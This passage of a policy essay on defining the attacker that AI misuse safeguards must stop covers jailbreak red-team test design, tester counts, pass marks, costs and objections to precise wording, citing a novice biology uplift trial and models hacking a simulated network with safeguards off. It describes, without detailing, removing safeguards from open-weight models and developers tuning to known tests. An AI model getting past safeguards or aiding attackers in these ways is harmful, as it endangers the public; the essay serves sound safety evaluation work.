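The entry on accounts needs a method as well as a number. If the developer actually banned its testers, they would spend much of the test opening new accounts, and the results would vary more. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose letting testers continue, telling them when they would have lost an account, and adding time to their scores for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of methods that testers can't legally try. Under the invented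 description, a tester who breaks the safeguards after 170 hours of work and eight bans scores 210 hours, which is over the limit and counts as a failure, but would have succeeded if the developer ignored bans.

The success entry also needs a rule about feedback. Clymer and colleagues consider three:

- Testers don't know the right answers and lose points for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic rule, because an attacker who acts on bad advice loses time. It stops working once testers have learned the answers from earlier rounds.
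- Testers don't know the answers but may submit as often as once every five minutes without penalty.
- Testers see the right answers in advance and only have to get the model to produce them, which makes their task easiest.

Clymer and colleagues use the second of the three rules and think that any of them could support a valid safety case. But a safeguard that passes under the first might fail under the third, so the description has to specify which rule applies.

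### How researchers made "novice" measurable

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, and so had to define "novice". They recruited adults with at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR, which measures genetic material. Of the 153 participants, 81 per cent were undergraduates and half came from biological fields.

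A recruiter can apply this definition with one question, but it would have included some people few would call novices, such as a computational biologist with a doctorate who had never worked at a laboratory bench. It is also unclear whether two weeks in each of the three techniques counts as two weeks of experience or six. The invented description avoids this problem by adding "in total".

Hong and colleagues also had to specify many of the other fields. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with email and messaging blocked. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Each task had a numerical standard for success, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

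Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

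Hong and colleagues described the trial's conditions fully enough for readers to see the finding's limits. The participants had a stocked laboratory, so the trial doesn't show how well novices could obtain materials or set up a laboratory themselves. It also doesn't cover novices who can ask an expert for help.

The trial is also a good model for how a developer could correct a mistake in its adversary description. After the laboratory work ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success at one task fivefold because they had been able to give participants only limited materials. They made the change before they knew which participants had used AI, and they reported it.

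The definition of a novice should still be usable in 2030, but the finding about novices was becoming outdated before the trial ended. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week trial, and participants began using them partway through. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

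### Why a budget no longer fixes skill

An attacker's budget used to roughly limit its ability, because expertise was expensive. That is now much less true of hacking. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

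RAND's weakest attacker class, the amateur, has a $1,000 budget, which would pay for five median runs. But the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which is closer to the work of a professional researcher.

The result doesn't show that an amateur with $168 could break into a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a setup error also gave the models the equivalent of a foothold inside, and the network was smaller than most companies'. But the models had no internet access, and the institute regards the result as a lower bound on what they can do.

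For an adversary description, the safeguards matter most. If the tools entry allows only publicly available models, the attacker can't use the unguarded version that the institute tested, but can remove the safeguards from any model with downloadable weights. The developer should therefore also test with the best of those models, and update the entry when a better one appears.

The date in the tools entry matters as much as the amount in the money entry. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt on the same network, although it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. An attacker with a fixed budget of $1,000 and the best unguarded model could therefore have become far more capable between July and December.

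New models come out too often for a developer to repeat the whole test for each one. Instead, it could have a few novices try the same ten old jailbreaking exercises every three months, using the latest tools. If novices went from solving two of the ten to solving six, the developer would know that people who fit the description had become much better at jailbreaking, and it would repeat the full test.

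### From the description to a pass mark

The 1-in-10 limit should come from an estimate of harm, because a limit based on what the safeguards can already manage would always produce a pass. Suppose that one in every 200 people who got past the safeguards would go on to carry out a serious attack, and that the developer and its regulator accept an average of no more than 0.01 such attacks a year, or one a century. With 20 attackers a year, the chance p that each one gets past the safeguards can be at most

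p = 0.01 / (20 × 1/200) = 0.10.

Clymer and colleagues use a more detailed version of this calculation. They estimate yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R once for a world with its guarded model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

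In this calculation, safeguards add a delay. Suppose a novice can use three answers a day, so an unguarded model would supply 90 useful answers in 30 days. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days of work, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. A novice who gives up after two months never reaches it, but one who is willing to spend a year still does, only later. The value of the safeguards therefore depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which the word "persistent" doesn't specify.

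#### How many testers?

To show that p is below 10 per cent, the developer could recruit people who fit the description and give each the full 200 hours. If p were exactly 10 per cent, the chance that all n testers would fail would be 0.9^n, which drops below 5 per cent at 29 testers. Unlike the earlier calculation based on total hours, this one doesn't assume that success is equally likely in every hour.

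However, a test that allows no successes will often fail a good safeguard. If only 2 per cent of attackers could succeed, there would be a 44 per cent chance that at least one of the 29 testers did. A larger test can allow a few successes and give the same confidence.

| Testers | Successes allowed | Hours of testing | Chance of passing if p is really 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5,800 | 56% |
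| 46 | 1 | 9,200 | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 12,200 | 88% |

The developer must choose a row before testing starts. If it began with 29 testers, saw one success and then added 17 more testers to reach the second row, it would have two chances to pass. The probability of wrongly passing a safeguard with a p of 10 per cent would rise from under 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

With the middle row, the test plan would be:

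1. An independent organisation recruits 46 people who fit the description and keeps the screening records.
2. Each tester gets $2,000, up to ten accounts, the public tools and 12 weeks.
3. The developer runs the same safeguards as it plans to deploy, and the organisation adds five hours to a tester's score for each ban.
4. The organisation keeps the 20 questions secret from the developer and grades the answers. Testers may submit an answer every five minutes.
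5. The safeguards pass if no more than one tester gets 16 satisfactory answers within 200 hours.
6. The developer publishes the result, including how far each unsuccessful tester got.

Testers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and ensuring they own no shares in the developer. They would also drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. Dropping them suits a test meant to be harder than real life, but it would make the 46 testers unrepresentative of the attackers in the description. If these testers still failed, the developer could be more confident in the safeguards, but if several succeeded, nobody could tell whether ordinary novices would have succeeded too.

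A single test before launch isn't enough, because people may later publish jailbreaks that the testers didn't have. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuing the tests while the model is in use, and the UK AI Security Institute also advises regular reassessment.

#### The price of a test

A trial of this size is practical. Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. The plan above needs 9,200 hours, less than half that total. At an assumed $100 an hour, wages would come to $920,000. The testers' budgets would add $92,000, bringing the total to about $1 million before the organisation's own costs.

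A leading developer could easily afford such a test once or twice a year, but a small company might not be able to. Small companies could reasonably share one if they used the same model and safeguards.

Publishing the description costs almost nothing compared with a full test, since it fits on a page. A developer could publish it before paying for that test and say that it had tested the safeguards against only part of the description, so readers would know what evidence was missing.

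### The case for open wording

Developers have serious reasons for preferring general language to a precise description, and the larger ones are not financial. Better drafting addresses only some of them.

#### Precise rules go out of date

Anthropic's first policy set some precise numbers for testing, such as using 1 per cent of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities and leaving a sixfold safety buffer. Because specific methods could become outdated, Anthropic replaced these in October 2024 with more general requirements, including one to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. It also stopped requiring predefined tests, which it thought might miss new risks or be much too cautious.

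Precise rules can distort work even before they become outdated. Anthropic found that requiring model evaluations every three months led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It now considers any specific list of required controls for future models "overly rigid".

This is a strong argument against fixing defences in advance but a weaker one against defining the attacker. A company that has promised a particular control may have to keep it after finding a better one, whereas a developer that promises to stop one person with $2,000 and 200 hours can use whatever defence works. Anthropic still expects a developer's safety argument to address particular sorts of actors, and a precise description of them would help it do so.

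Publishing dated versions of the adversary description would deal with most of the remaining problem. Anthropic updated its policy five times between February and July 2026 and recorded the changes each time, so it could have corrected an outdated attacker budget within weeks.

But a company could also use each update to make the standard easier to meet. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap merely because it can't meet them. That is a good principle, although outsiders can't easily check a company's motives. They could check whether a new version applied only to tests that had not begun, and whether the company had also reported the latest result under the old version.

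A company would still have to keep the description current, or it could end up with a precise promise about an attacker who no longer mattered.

#### Real attackers don't follow a list

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works with experts to identify the scenarios that could lead to them. It has no fixed set of evaluations for all its models, because it considers the science of evaluation young and expects the appropriate tests to change. A fixed list of attack techniques would also become outdated. A tester who tries only last year's 40 best-known jailbreaks will miss the unlisted ones that a determined attacker will look for.

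The fourteen fields avoid this problem because they limit an attacker's resources and leave the choice of technique to the testers. They can also be used with scenarios, because a scenario explains how an attack might happen and the fields add who carries it out and with what. Meta plans to publish the time and resources spent on its evaluations and the access its evaluators had, so it will already have several of the figures these fields require.

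A harder problem is that real attackers trade one resource for another. Someone with $20,000 and 20 hours exceeds the invented limit on money but has a tenth of the time allowed. The promise doesn't cover this person, even though they may be less dangerous than the attacker described.

Developers can reduce this problem by testing against a range of attackers. Besides the novice, they might include a skilled individual with $20,000 and 400 hours, and a group of five with $500,000 and six months. Developers would not have to promise to stop all three. If the safeguards stopped the novice, usually stopped the skilled individual and rarely stopped the group, readers would learn far more than from a claim about "persistent" attackers.

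Worked examples would help with other borderline cases. The developer could describe ten invented people and state whether each fits the adversary description. For example, it might say that a nurse who once spent a week in a research laboratory fits, but two brothers who share an account do not. Some people will always fall between the profiles, so this objection still applies, though less strongly.

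#### A published limit could help attackers

An attacker who reads that a company tested its safeguards for 200 hours may plan to spend 300. Publishing exclusions could be worse, because a company that says its promise doesn't cover accounts with a research exemption tells attackers which accounts to steal. Attackers could also compare companies and choose the one with the weakest promise.

Publishing the number of hours is less risky than it may seem. From a pass, an attacker would learn that fewer than 1 in 10 similar people are likely to succeed in 200 hours, but not whether 300 hours would be enough. Anthropic published the groups that its 2025 security standard did not cover, so at least one leading developer has found this kind of disclosure acceptable.

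A confidential annex could hold the dangerous details, including the test questions, the behaviour that triggers a ban, attacks that worked, and any excluded attack route that was still open. The public could still see the attacker's budget, time, skill and headcount, along with the pass mark and the result.

Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports would be a good model for the annex, because the company must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. An outside reviewer of the annex could also judge whether the company had hidden anything the public needed.

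The objection still applies to routes that remain open, and the public would have to trust a reviewer to assess those. It also applies to companies with weak safeguards, because a precise promise would make their weakness easier to find. These companies would have the strongest reason to keep their wording vague, even though their customers would have the most to gain from precision.

#### Developers would prepare for the test

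A company that knows the exact test can improve its score without making its model much safer. It could train its classifiers on the test questions, or on the favourite methods of a small group of regular testers. It might also focus on the attacker described and neglect a slightly different one, such as a pair of friends with $3,000. With a less specific term, the company would at least have to consider a wider range of attackers.

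Clymer and colleagues partly guard against this. Their hypothetical developer doesn't train its safeguards on the testers' requests, except through routine repairs it would also make after launch. It would also help to keep the questions secret, replace them for each test, and have an outside organisation choose the testers.

The questions also have to represent many possible routes to harm. When there are too many to cover, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, for example because they resemble harmless work. If testers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get help with the others.

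An auditor could also add one unannounced attacker, such as the pair of friends, to each round. The developer would know the published pass mark but couldn't prepare for every variation. The extra result shouldn't decide whether the developer had kept its promise, since the promise didn't cover that attacker, but a much worse result would suggest that the developer had prepared too narrowly.

These measures make preparation harder but don't prevent it. Over several rounds, a developer will learn what its testers tend to do, and its scores will probably improve somewhat faster than its safety.

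#### Some of the numbers are guesses

A developer can measure how long its testers need, but it has to estimate how many people would try to make a biological weapon. The pass mark depends heavily on that estimate, which here is 20 attackers a year. If there were five, each could have a 40 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards without the expected harm exceeding the same limit. If there were 80, the chance would have to be 2.5 per cent or less, and to show that, the developer would need 119 testers to try and all fail.

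The estimate that one in 200 successful jailbreakers would carry out an attack is just as uncertain, and it will rise if models become better at guiding people through practical work. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Choosing cautious values for every input only partly solves this problem, because overly cautious evaluations could, they warn, "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

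The developer can publish its assumptions and show how the pass mark changes with them. A reader who expects 80 attackers could then see that a test with 46 people was too small. The objection that these assumptions are guesses is still the hardest to answer, because careful drafting can't reveal how many attackers there are. But it applies to open wording too. A company that promises to stop a "persistent, low-resourced actor" still has to decide when it has tested enough, and that decision depends on the same guesses, which readers can't dispute because they are unpublished.
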